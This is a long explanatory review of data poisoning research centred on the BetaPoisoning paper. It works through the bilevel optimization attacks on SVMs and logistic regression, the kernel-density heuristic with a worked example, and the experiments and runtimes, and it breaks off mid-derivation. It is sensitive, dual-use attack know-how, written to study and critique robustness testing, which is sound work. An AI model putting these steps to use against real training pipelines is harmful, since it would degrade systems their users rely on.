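# "The Hammer and the Nut": Ambra Demontis and co-authors on cheap poisoning attacks against linear classifiers

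## Data poisoning and the case for two-level optimization

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training data so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as they want. This is possible because developers often train models on data from strangers. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was designed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them.

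Crude poisoning needs no mathematics. But researchers trying to do as much harm as possible with a few training examples have usually treated the choice of those examples as a bilevel (two-level) optimization problem. The attacker tries a candidate example, retrains the model with it, measures the damage, adjusts the example and repeats, which takes a lot of computation. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker needs all that retraining when the victim is a linear classifier, one of the simplest models in use. The hammer of the title is bilevel optimization and the nut is the linear classifier. They concluded that bilevel optimization is unnecessary for this task, because BetaPoisoning, a rule of their own that needs little computation, did comparable damage in their tests by putting wrongly labelled points where a class is densest.

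*The Hammer and the Nut* appeared at the 2021 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). dblp lists its six authors as Antonio Cinà, Sebastiano Vascon, Ambra Demontis, Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and Marcello Pelillo. Demontis, Biggio and Roli worked at the University of Cagliari, and the other three at Ca' Foscari University of Venice. Demontis received her doctorate from Cagliari in 2018 and became an assistant professor there. She had already co-written two attacks of the computationally demanding kind, published in 2017 and 2019. Biggio had co-written both, as well as an earlier one from 2012, so the 2021 paper is partly a criticism of their own method.

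### Linear classifiers and threat models

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and picks a class by the sign of the resulting score. For an input $x$, the score is $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are the model's parameters, written together as $\theta$. The boundary between the two classes, where the score is zero, is flat. With images, the features can be pixel values, so a 28-by-28-pixel picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 features.

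Training means finding the parameters that minimize an objective with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}, \theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

The sum on the right is the training loss, which penalizes every example that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong. Each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero for examples safely on the correct side of the boundary and rises linearly for the rest. Logistic regression uses a smooth curve of similar shape, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$. Neither loss has an upper bound, so a mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary can add so much to the objective that the best fit is a tilted boundary that misclassifies correctly labelled examples.

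The first term is regularization, which keeps the weights small and so limits how strongly the classifier responds to any one feature. The regularization parameter $C$ controls the strength of this term. A larger $C$ means weaker regularization, so the model follows its training data more closely, including any poisoned examples.

In availability poisoning, which many papers call indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to cause enough errors on inputs in general to make the system useless to its legitimate users. Integrity poisoning causes errors only on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves overall accuracy alone. For example, a poisoned face-recognition system might admit anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses. BetaPoisoning is an availability attack.

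How much harm an attacker can do also depends on what the attacker knows. Cinà and colleagues consider four kinds of knowledge: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters it learned. A white-box attacker knows all four, as developers do when they test their own system, but few outsiders know this much. A gray-box attacker has partial information. A black-box attacker has to collect surrogate data that resemble the victim's training set and train a surrogate model on them. The attacker then crafts the poison against the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the real target.

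### The bilevel problem and its gradient

Suppose the attacker may add one poisoning point, with features $x_p$ and label $y_p$. The attacker fixes the label in advance and looks for the most harmful features:

$$\max_{x_p}\; L(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, \theta^\star)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup (x_p, y_p),\, \theta\big), \qquad x_{\mathrm{lb}} \preceq x_p \preceq x_{\mathrm{ub}}$$

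In the outer problem, the attacker maximizes the loss $L$ on a validation set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}$ of clean examples. In the inner problem, the victim trains as usual on the original data plus the poisoning point, which produces the parameters $\theta^\star$. The last condition keeps every feature within its permitted range, for instance between black and white for a pixel. (The introduction to *The Hammer and the Nut* mistakenly describes the inner problem as reducing accuracy on the poisoned training set. In the equations, the victim fits that set as well as possible.) With several poisoning points, the attacker usually optimizes one at a time while holding the others fixed.

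Trying every possible image is hopeless in 784 dimensions, so the attacker climbs. At each step the attacker works out which small change to $x_p$ would raise the validation loss fastest, makes it, and repeats. The difficulty is that $x_p$ is not in the validation set. For a linear model written in terms of its weights, it affects the validation loss only through the trained parameters, and the chain rule gives

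$$\nabla_{x_p} L = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta L$ is easy to compute. The other factor is the rate at which the trained parameters shift as the poisoning point moves, and $\theta^\star$ comes out of a training run, with no formula to differentiate. The way around this is to use what training guarantees. At the optimum the gradient of the training objective is zero, so $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = 0$, and this has to stay true wherever the attacker puts $x_p$. Differentiating the condition with respect to $x_p$ gives

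$$\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L} = 0$$

and solving for the unknown rate and substituting it above yields

$$\nabla_{x_p} L = -\,\big(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training objective. If the model has a single parameter, training leaves it at the bottom of a valley in the objective. Moving the poisoning point tilts the valley slightly, and the bottom shifts by the tilt divided by the curvature. With $p$ parameters, the curvature is a $p \times p$ matrix, and dividing by it means multiplying by its inverse.

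That inversion is the main computational burden. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that computing and inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. A linear classifier has about one parameter per feature, so going from MNIST to the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 features each, multiplies the number of parameters by about four and the inversion time by about sixty. The attacker also has to retrain the model and compute a new gradient at every step of the gradient ascent. A numerical method called conjugate gradient descent avoids forming the inverse explicitly, but it still needs the model trained almost exactly to its optimum, because the derivation assumes a gradient of zero.

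### What the expense buys

A robustness test is meant to find out how badly a model can fail. The bilevel problem defines this as the greatest loss on clean data that an attacker with given means can cause. A rule of thumb maximizes something else and assumes that damage will follow. If it does little harm, the tester cannot tell whether the model is robust or the rule is poor. The gradient, by contrast, accounts for everything that determines how the model will respond, including its loss, its regularization and the rest of its training data. To study a more restricted attacker, a tester can add the restriction to the constraints and keep the same method. Muñoz-González and colleagues put the case strongly, claiming that attacks with perfect knowledge reveal upper bounds on the loss of performance.

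This argument supports the two-level formulation well, but it gives weaker support to any particular way of solving it. The validation loss has many peaks as a function of $x_p$, and a hill-climbing method stops at the nearest one. The damage an attack achieves is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, which may be much higher.

The approach began with Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Earlier researchers had poisoned spam filters and simple anomaly detectors, but their methods did not carry over easily to other learning algorithms. The 2012 attack copies an ordinary training example, flips its label, and moves it uphill along the gradient in small steps of fixed size, updating the SVM after each one. The structure of an SVM's solution allows a different form of the gradient, which requires inverting a matrix with one row for each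 training example exactly on the margin, plus one for the offset. The matrix's size therefore does not depend directly on the number of pixels. The steps are small because the formula holds only while the same examples stay on the margin.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images and $C = 1$. In the runs they show, a single poisoning point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started from an ordinary example with a changed label, which is itself a label-flip attack, and this did far less harm than the optimized point. In the images, the optimization straightened the bottom of a 7 until the digit resembled a 1. However, a single point was about 1% of the training data, which is not a negligible share, and the results varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small data sets. They also called their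 method "arguably a crude algorithmic procedure" and claimed only that it finds good local maxima.

They also noted that the attack is limited in practice because the attacker has to control the label of the injected point. A spammer, for example, cannot decide how recipients will mark a message. This is less of an obstacle in some systems. PDFRate, an online malware detector that Muñoz-González and colleagues describe, lets users who submit files confirm or reject its verdicts, so a malicious user can supply wrong labels directly.

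The 2012 paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award in 2022. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the awards committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning.

### Two extensions, in 2017 and 2019

Demontis was the third of seven authors on the 2017 paper, which aimed to reduce the computation needed for the attack. Its method, back-gradient optimization, drops the requirement that the victim's training reach an exact optimum. The attacker runs a fixed number $T$ of ordinary training steps, then goes through them in reverse, working out how the poisoning point influenced the parameters at each step. The attacker reconstructs the steps along the way instead of storing them all, and does not need to invert a Hessian. The time to compute each gradient grows in proportion to $T$, which ranged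 from 60 to 200 in the main experiments. The method requires only that training proceed by smooth updates, as it does for neural networks. Demontis's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, likewise presents a poisoning attack that works against a broad range of classifiers, including neural networks.

The attack worked well against linear models. On a collection of spam and legitimate email, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data pushed the error of two linear classifiers up to 30%. On all ten MNIST digits, fewer than 6% of poisoning points almost doubled the error of logistic regression, while random label flips did much less damage. Muñoz-González and colleagues also put ten poisoning points among 1,000 training images for a deep network with more than 450,000 parameters, and its error barely moved. In the same setting, the error of logistic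 regression rose from 2% to 4.3%. The experiment used so few poisoning points that it is only a proof of concept, but the attack clearly worked better on the linear classifier than on the deep network, the harder target for which it had been redesigned.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, presented at USENIX Security in 2019, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) turned to attackers with limited knowledge. They introduced a poisoning attack on logistic regression that uses the gradient of the validation loss itself; an earlier attack on that model had maximized a different objective. They also examined when poison crafted against a surrogate model will harm the real target. This depends on the size of the target's gradients, how closely the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how much the surrogate's loss changes from one training sample to another.

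In tests on MNIST eights and nines, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoning points, poisoning harmed weakly regularized models more than strongly regularized models of the same type. This matches the theory for the SVM, whose poisoning gradient is proportional to a quantity that cannot exceed $C$. The best surrogates for poisoning were generally regularized about as strongly as the target.

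For some pairs of models in these tests, points crafted against a surrogate did more damage than points crafted with full knowledge of the target. Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the optimization to a better local maximum. Whatever the reason, the white-box attack missed the worst case in those instances, so the "upper bounds" of the 2017 paper are best read as the highest damage found so far.

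### The missing shortcut

By 2021 integrity attackers could avoid solving the bilevel problem by using feature collision. The attacker picks one input for the model to misclassify and slightly alters a training example of another class until the model's feature extractor, the part of a neural network that turns raw input into a more useful internal description, produces nearly identical descriptions of the two. Writing the extractor as $\phi$, the training example as $x$, the alteration as $\delta$ and the chosen input as $z$, the attacker minimizes $\lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(z) \rVert^2$. A classifier then trained on those descriptions tends to give $z$ the label of the altered example. The attacker can find $\delta$ without retraining the victim, but Cinà and colleagues note in their survey that the method assumes that the extractor stays fixed and that the attacker knows it well.

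An availability attacker wants to spoil the model's answers everywhere, so there is no single input to collide with. Every optimized availability attack that Cinà and colleagues reviewed in 2021 still involved retraining the victim or differentiating through its training, and they wrote that efficient heuristics for availability poisoning did not yet exist. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because label flipping is an availability attack that takes little compute. The later survey, whose authors include all six from the 2021 paper, describes heuristics from the previous decade for choosing which labels to flip. Those heuristics leave the examples' features unchanged. Cinà and colleagues had found no method that, like feature collision for integrity attacks, quickly constructs new poisoning points without involving the victim's model.

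## The case for a simple heuristic: how BetaPoisoning works

Cinà and colleagues designed BetaPoisoning to fill this gap. The attacker picks a target class, estimates where its examples lie most densely, and adds points there labeled as another class. For example, if the model has to tell 4s from 0s, the attacker might add images that resemble an average 0 and label them as 4s. The attacker never calculates how the victim's model will respond.

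If all the target examples lie on one side of a flat boundary, so does every point between them, including their average. If one of those points carries the other class's label, no flat boundary can classify all the training data correctly. Cinà and colleagues say the data set is then no longer linearly separable.

In high dimensions that description is only approximately right. Their largest CIFAR-10 attack put 75 poisoning points among 300 training images, and each image is a point in 3,072 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the classes, whatever the labels. But it may need very large weights to do so. Suppose every target example scores at least 1 and the mislabelled point $x_p$ scores at most $-1$, so that none of them incurs any hinge loss. The score of an average is the average of the scores, so the target examples' average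 $\bar{x}$ also scores at least 1. Hence $w^\top(\bar{x} - x_p) \ge 2$, and

$$\lVert w\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\lVert \bar{x} - x_p\rVert}$$

The closer the poisoning point is to the class average, the larger the weights needed to fit it. A regularized classifier may therefore learn a boundary that misclassifies some examples. If regularization is weak enough to permit the large weights, the boundary depends on small, accidental differences between the poisoning point and the average.

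This also helps explain how BetaPoisoning differs from random label flips. A relabelled ordinary example can be far from the average of its class, and a classifier may fit it with modest weights. Cinà and colleagues similarly point out that a randomly chosen example may come from a low-density region, where a wrong label does little harm.

### Dense regions and worst-case regions

A poisoning point does not do the most damage where the target class is densest. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with two heat maps of a two-dimensional data set in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. The first map shades each possible position of a poisoning point by the bilevel objective, which is the validation loss that a point there would cause. It peaks towards the bottom-left. The second map shades each position by the density of the target class, and it peaks in a quite different place, over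 that class's cloud. Cinà and colleagues therefore call their own solution counter-intuitive.

The two peaks differ because the loss on a mislabelled point has no upper bound, so a distant point pulls harder on the boundary than one in the middle of the class. In a similar two-dimensional test in 2012, Biggio and colleagues used gradient ascent, which moved the attack point to a corner of the square they had confined it to. Without that limit it would have kept going, since the validation loss of a linear SVM can rise indefinitely as the point moves outwards.

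In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a related result for a simplified case, where the two classes are bell curves of equal width on a line and the classifier minimizes hinge loss with a weight of either 1 or $-1$. Under mild conditions, an attacker can do the greatest possible damage using only points at the two ends of the permitted range.

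The case for BetaPoisoning therefore depends on poisoning points in dense regions being harmful enough in practice and much easier to find than the bilevel solution, which the method does not approximate.

### The density estimate and the mixture

To find a dense region, the attacker needs surrogate examples of the target class. Call this set $X_t$ and the number of examples in it $n_t$. The attacker looks for the point $x_p$, within the permitted range, that maximizes

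$$P(x_p \mid y_t) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x \in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the target class. This is a kernel density estimate. Each example contributes a bump of height 1 centred on itself, and the estimate at any point is the average height of the bumps there. The formula omits the constant that would make it a true probability density, but the constant would not move the peak.

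The bandwidth $h$ controls the width of the bumps. If it is too small, every example becomes an isolated spike, and if it is too large, the density is nearly the same everywhere. Cinà and colleagues set $h$ to the average distance between all pairs of target examples. They took this rule from *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013), which used the same formula in an attack on clustering to estimate how likely each example was to belong to each cluster. Biggio and colleagues justified the rule on practical grounds, saying that it avoided extreme values and "gave reasonable results".

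A drawback of the rule is that its result depends on the scale of the features, because the bandwidth $h$ is a distance but the formula divides a squared distance by it. Multiplying every feature by ten makes the squared distances a hundred times larger and $h$ only ten times larger, so the bumps become narrower relative to the data. Cinà and colleagues divided pixel values by 255 before the attack. On the raw values, every exponent would have been 255 times as large.

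At a peak inside the permitted range, the gradient of the density is zero, so $x_p$ must be a weighted average of the target examples, with more weight on nearby ones. When the bumps are wide, the weights are almost equal, so the peak is close to the ordinary average of the class. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, plotted BetaPoisoning points made from MNIST digits and found them bunched near the target class's average, which also makes them easier to detect.

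Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü (2022), in *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models*, tried four bump shapes, each with three ways of measuring distance, and found that the choice of shape can significantly change the damage to linear models. The Gaussian formula may therefore not be the strongest version of the heuristic.

Searching for the peak pixel by pixel would mean adjusting 784 numbers for an MNIST image. To reduce this, the attacker builds the poisoning point from $k$ surrogate examples of the target class, called prototypes:

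$$x_p = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i x_i$$

The attacker now has to adjust only the coefficients $\beta_i$, which give the attack its name. Cinà and colleagues found 15 prototypes sufficient for MNIST and used up to 30 for CIFAR-10. The coefficients can be negative and do not have to add up to one, so the mixture can be brighter or darker than any of its prototypes. However, the attacker can create only images that are mixtures of the chosen prototypes.

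### The algorithm

The attacker first chooses a target class and a false label, both of which Cinà and colleagues picked at random. The attacker then makes each poisoning point as follows:

1. Draw $k$ prototypes at random from the surrogate examples of the target class.
2. Give each $\beta_i$ a random starting value between 0 and 1.
3. Form the mixture and clip it, which means replacing any feature value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value.
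4. Estimate the density at the resulting point.
5. Move the coefficients uphill by setting $\beta \leftarrow \beta + 0.01\,\nabla_\beta P$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the density changes by less than 0.00001 from one round to the next, then form and clip the final mixture and attach the false label.

For the gradient in step 5, the chain rule gives $\partial P/\partial \beta_i = x_i^\top \nabla_{x_p} P$ where clipping has no effect, so a coefficient rises if adding more of its prototype would move the mixture towards a denser region. With 15 prototypes, the random starting coefficients add up to about 7.5 on average, which makes the first mixture far too bright, and clipping turns many of its pixels pure white. The early rounds mostly correct this. Cinà's later doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, gives a slightly different version that clips the point again after each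 step.

This procedure does not require training a model, and each round takes only one pass through the surrogate examples of the target class. The poisoning points are independent of one another, so an attacker who wants 100 of them can run the procedure 100 times in parallel. The attacker needs surrogate data, knowledge of the features, and the ability to insert points with chosen labels. The attack works without access to the victim's training set or the model's parameters, and without knowing whether the victim is an SVM or a logistic regression.

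Because its formula uses only examples from the target class, BetaPoisoning doesn't account for how its points affect the model. It places them in the same region whether the other class is close or far away, and whether the model is fragile or robust.

### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number between $-10$ and 10, and the attacker holds three surrogate examples of the target class, at 1, 3 and 5. The distances between pairs are 2, 2 and 4, so $h = 8/3$. At the middle example the density is

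$$P(3) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(e^{-4/h} + 1 + e^{-4/h}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + 2e^{-1.5}\right) \approx 0.482$$

and this is the highest value anywhere on the line.

Suppose the prototypes are 1 and 5, and both coefficients start at 0.9. The first mixture is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.4$, where the density is 0.353 and its slope is about $-0.164$. Multiplying the slope by each prototype gives gradients of $-0.164$ and $-0.821$ for the two coefficients. After one step at rate 0.01, the coefficients are about 0.898 and 0.892, and the mixture is about 5.36. Further steps move the mixture towards the density's peak at 3. The density is nearly flat around the peak, so the stopping rule ends the run slightly early, at about 3.2 after roughly 300 steps.

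Rescaling the data changes the outcome. If the target examples were at 10, 30 and 50, with prototypes at 10 and 50 and the same starting coefficients, the attack would start at 54 and stop at 50, the nearest peak. Each example would have its own peak because the bumps would be so narrow.

To see the harm, suppose that, on the original scale, the victim's training set has 67 target examples at each of 1, 3 and 5, and 200 examples of the other class at $-3$. The clean maximum-margin boundary is at $-1$, halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. The attacker adds 100 points at 3 with the other class's label, a poisoning budget of 20%. The victim minimizes hinge loss without regularization.

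Let the target class be the positive one. The clean classifier scores $-1$ at $-3$ and 1 at 1, so its slope is $1/2$ and its score at 3 is 2. Each mislabelled point at 3 therefore incurs a loss of 3. Suppose training reduces the slope by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ while keeping the score at $-3$ fixed. The score at 3 falls by $6\varepsilon$, which reduces the loss over the 100 mislabelled points by $600\varepsilon$. The score at 1 falls by $4\varepsilon$, which adds a loss of $268\varepsilon$ over the 67 examples there. Reducing the slope therefore lowers the total loss until the slope reaches $1/3$, where the score at 3 is 1. Any further reduction would also add loss on the 67 correctly labelled examples at 3, so the loss added would be $670\varepsilon$, more than the $600\varepsilon$ removed. Training stops at a slope of $1/3$, with the boundary at 0.

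None of the original training examples is on the wrong side yet, but a new target example at $-0.5$ would be. With 120 mislabelled points, a budget of 23%, the saving rises to $720\varepsilon$ and the slope falls further, to $1/4$. The boundary is then at 1, where a third of the target class lies, and any new target example slightly to the left of 1 is misclassified.

Random label flips would work equally well in this example. If the attacker flipped the labels of 33 copied examples at each of 1, 3 and 5, the boundary would move to 0, as it would with 99 points at 3. As long as every mislabelled point incurs a loss, only the number and average position of these points affect the boundary. Any advantage of BetaPoisoning over random flips must therefore come from data with more dimensions, where a classifier can fit scattered mislabelled points individually.

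Now suppose that all 201 target examples are at 3. The class has the same average as before but no spread. The clean boundary is at 0, and adding 100 mislabelled points at 3 doesn't move it, because the 201 correct labels outnumber them, so no prediction changes. The data can no longer be separated, as the attacker intended, but the only errors are on the attacker's own points. Making the data inseparable is therefore not enough to cause harm. The attack works when some target examples are close enough to the boundary for training to misclassify them in order to fit the poisoning points, and when there are enough poisoning points for this to lower the training loss.

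Position matters at least as much. If the attacker puts the 100 mislabelled points at 10, the end of the permitted range, the loss-minimizing classifier has a slope of zero and assigns every input to the other class. This happens whether the target class is spread out or concentrated at 3. On this line, as in the two heat maps, placing the points at the densest spot is far from the most damaging choice.

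Spread also appears to matter for stronger attacks on real data. Suya and colleagues tested four existing attacks, not including BetaPoisoning, with poisoning points equal to 3% of the clean training set. They measured the gap between the class averages and the spread within the classes along the direction of the classifier's weights. For MNIST sixes and nines, the gap was 6.9 times the spread, and the best attack raised a linear SVM's error by 2.7 percentage points. For a collection of Enron emails, the gap was only 1.2 times the spread, and the best attack raised the error by 31.9 points. The permitted range was also much wider relative to the gap in the Enron data, so spread alone may not explain the difference.

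## Whether the heuristic does as much damage at lower cost

BetaPoisoning does not search for the most harmful position, so only experiments can show whether it does enough harm to replace the bilevel attacks. Cinà and colleagues compared it with random label flips and two bilevel attacks, the 2012 attack on SVMs and the 2019 attack on logistic regression. They concluded that it did comparable or greater damage, and in their timings it ran about 6 to 2,600 times faster than the bilevel attacks.

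### The experiments

Cinà and colleagues attacked linear SVMs and logistic regression classifiers trained to distinguish two kinds of image, with $C = 1$ or, for weaker regularization, $C = 100$. For MNIST, they used 4 vs 0 and 9 vs 8, two of the three pairs in the 2012 experiments, with 400 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test images per pair. For CIFAR-10, they used frogs vs ships and horses vs ships, with 300 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test images per pair. They ran every experiment five times and measured accuracy on the test images, which none of the attacks had used.

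The bilevel attacks used the victim's own training images and the validation images on which they measured damage, while BetaPoisoning and the label flips used only the validation images, as surrogate data. Cinà warns in the doctoral thesis that comparing attacks under different assumptions can be unfair, since an attacker who knows less may reasonably do worse. Here BetaPoisoning had less information than the bilevel attacks, which makes equal damage more impressive.

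However, the surrogate images came from the same collection as the training images and outnumbered them, by 1,000 to 400 for MNIST and 500 to 300 for CIFAR-10. Few outsiders would hold more such data than the victim does, and Cinà and colleagues did not test BetaPoisoning with fewer surrogate images. They also did not run a bilevel attack on surrogate data alone, although Muñoz-González and colleagues had described one in 2017, in which the attacker splits the surrogate data in two, trains a stand-in model on one part and measures the damage on the other.

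Cinà and colleagues chose the two CIFAR-10 pairs that the classifiers separated most accurately before poisoning. The high starting accuracy leaves room for a large drop, but the results may not carry over to classes that a linear model already confuses. Both pairs also include ships.

Cinà and colleagues also infer from the CIFAR-10 results that their attack is effective "even on large datasets". But each victim trained on only 300 of the 12,000 pictures of frogs and ships in CIFAR-10. In every experiment, the victim had fewer training images than features, even counting the poisoned images, so there was almost always a flat boundary that fitted every label, including the wrong ones. With many more images than features, there usually isn't one, and fitting the mislabelled points then means misclassifying some correctly labelled ones. The experiments don't show how well BetaPoisoning would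 work in that case.

### Damage

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of poisoning points rose. Cinà and colleagues describe the damage from BetaPoisoning as comparable to that from the bilevel attack, or greater when regularization was weak, and they report consistent results on CIFAR-10. They give the accuracies only as curves, with no table or statistical test, so "comparable" is a judgement made by eye.

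Five runs are also too few for a two-sided binomial test to establish that either attack is better, even if it wins every run. The test gives the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if each side had an even chance of winning each run. Demontis and colleagues used it with ten runs in 2019 to compare weakly and strongly regularized models. If one side wins all ten, the probability is $2 \times (1/2)^{10} \approx 0.002$. If one side wins all five out of five, the probability is $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

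The classifiers were more vulnerable at $C = 100$ than at $C = 1$. Cinà and colleagues explain this with an argument from the 2019 paper that strongly regularized classifiers tend to have smaller input gradients, so they learn smoother functions that are harder to attack. That explanation suits an attack that follows the gradient of the validation loss, but BetaPoisoning does not use that gradient. A more direct explanation is that a classifier needs large weights to fit poison near the class average. Setting $C = 100$ penalizes large weights only lightly compared with training errors, so the classifier fits the poison more closely.

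It is less clear why BetaPoisoning gains on the bilevel attack when regularization is weak. One possible reason is that the bilevel search stops too soon. Demontis and colleagues found that poisoning digits crafted against weakly regularized models, including an SVM with $C = 100$, differed only slightly from their starting images, which they attributed to local maxima close to the starting point. These slight changes were still very effective, but a search that stops at the first local maximum may miss much higher ones. If so, BetaPoisoning did better at $C = 100$ partly because the bilevel attack was weaker there.

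Both rival attacks climb to a local maximum and stop there, so Cinà and colleagues are wrong to say in their conclusion that these attacks "solve exactly the bi-level optimization problem". Matching them shows that BetaPoisoning is about as harmful as two particular searches, but it could still do far less damage than the worst possible attack.

The rival attacks could also have searched more thoroughly. Cinà and colleagues ran them with SecML, a software library for testing machine-learning security that Demontis and Biggio helped to write. For attacks with many poisoning points, Muñoz-González and colleagues recommend several passes over the whole set, since the best place for one point depends on the others. The SecML documentation gives a default of one round of re-optimization, and Cinà and colleagues do not state how many they used. Trying several starting points would help too, as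 Demontis and colleagues did in some of their attacks on already trained models to avoid poor local maxima.

A useful experiment would be to start the gradient search from the BetaPoisoning points. SecML can start from a given set of points, so this would need little new code. If the search then raised the validation loss sharply, BetaPoisoning would be well short of even a local maximum. A small rise would be weaker evidence in its favour, because there might be higher maxima elsewhere.

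Cinà and colleagues also tested SVMs on three MNIST digits at once, using two randomly chosen sets (3, 5 and 7, and 0, 4 and 9). They again used 400 training images and found that accuracy fell more at $C = 100$. The 2012 attack handles only two classes, so they compared BetaPoisoning only with random label flipping. They take the comparison as proof that BetaPoisoning also works with more than two classes.

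Muñoz-González and colleagues had already used a multiclass bilevel attack against logistic regression on all ten digits, so Cinà and colleagues could have included that attack in the three-class test by using logistic regression as the target classifier.

### Running times

The evidence on running time is much clearer. Cinà and colleagues timed the attacks on an Intel Xeon E5-2690 v3 processor with a poisoning budget of 20%, or 100 points for MNIST and 75 for CIFAR-10. The table gives their average times in seconds, with ratios calculated from the unrounded times.

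| Victim | Classes | $C$ | Bilevel attack (s) | BetaPoisoning (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM | 4 vs 0 | 1 | 123 | 11.1 | 11 |
| SVM | 4 vs 0 | 100 | 149 | 11.4 | 13 |
| SVM | 9 vs 8 | 1 | 132 | 11.1 | 12 |
| SVM | 9 vs 8 | 100 | 168 | 11.3 | 15 |
| SVM | frog vs ship | 1 | 116 | 7.0 | 17 |
| SVM | frog vs ship | 100 | 40 | 6.8 | 6 |
| SVM | horse vs ship | 1 | 79 | 6.4 | 12 |
| SVM | horse vs ship | 100 | 47 | 6.5 | 7 |
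| Logistic regression | 4 vs 0 | 1 | 261 | 10.7 | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 4 vs 0 | 100 | 460 | 11.1 | 42 |
| Logistic regression | 9 vs 8 | 1 | 285 | 11.2 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 9 vs 8 | 100 | 458 | 11.5 | 40 |
| Logistic regression | frog vs ship | 1 | 16,851 | 8.9 | 1,896 |
| Logistic regression | frog vs ship | 100 | 6,386 | 8.8 | 724 |
| Logistic regression | horse vs ship | 1 | 17,789 | 6.7 | 2,643 |
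| Logistic regression | horse vs ship | 100 | 7,030 | 6.6 | 1,068 |

BetaPoisoning was faster in every case and took about a tenth of a second per poisoning point. How much faster it was depended mainly on the victim model. Against SVMs it was 6 to 17 times faster, but the bilevel attack never averaged more than three minutes, so an attacker with one model to poison would gain little from the speed. Against logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the bilevel attack took between nearly two hours and five hours, or about four minutes per poisoning point at its slowest.

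The SVM times did not rise on CIFAR-10, although its images have almost four times as many features. This fits Biggio and colleagues' formula, in which the size of the matrix does not depend directly on the number of pixels. For logistic regression, the matrix in Demontis and colleagues' formula has one row per feature, plus one for the offset.

The time needed to invert this matrix grows with the cube of its size, so if inversion took up nearly all the time, the attack would be about 60 times slower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The measured time for frog vs ship (CIFAR-10) was 64 times that for 4 vs 0 (MNIST) at $C = 1$, which looks close to that estimate, but only 14 times at $C = 100$.

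The match at $C = 1$ is partly a coincidence, because the CIFAR-10 attack made only 75 points instead of 100. The time per poisoning point rose 86-fold at $C = 1$ and 19-fold at $C = 100$. The CIFAR-10 experiments also used fewer training and validation images. Most importantly, total time depends on the number of steps in the search as well as the time per step, and Cinà and colleagues do not report the number of steps. Weaker regularization made the attack on logistic regression slower on MNIST and faster on CIFAR-10, so the number of steps may well have differed between the two. The timings are compatible with cubic growth in the time per step but do not confirm it.

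The longest times also reflect how the attacker does the algebra. In the formula from the 2019 paper, the Hessian for the weights of a logistic regression is

$$\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = I + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, x_i x_i^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z_i$ is a positive number that depends on how confidently the model classifies example $i$. Each of the $n$ training examples changes the identity matrix in only one direction. If $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the training examples and $Z$ is the diagonal matrix of the $z_i$, a standard identity gives

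$$\left(I + C X Z X^\top\right)^{-1} = I - X\left(\tfrac{1}{C} Z^{-1} + X^\top X\right)^{-1} X^\top$$

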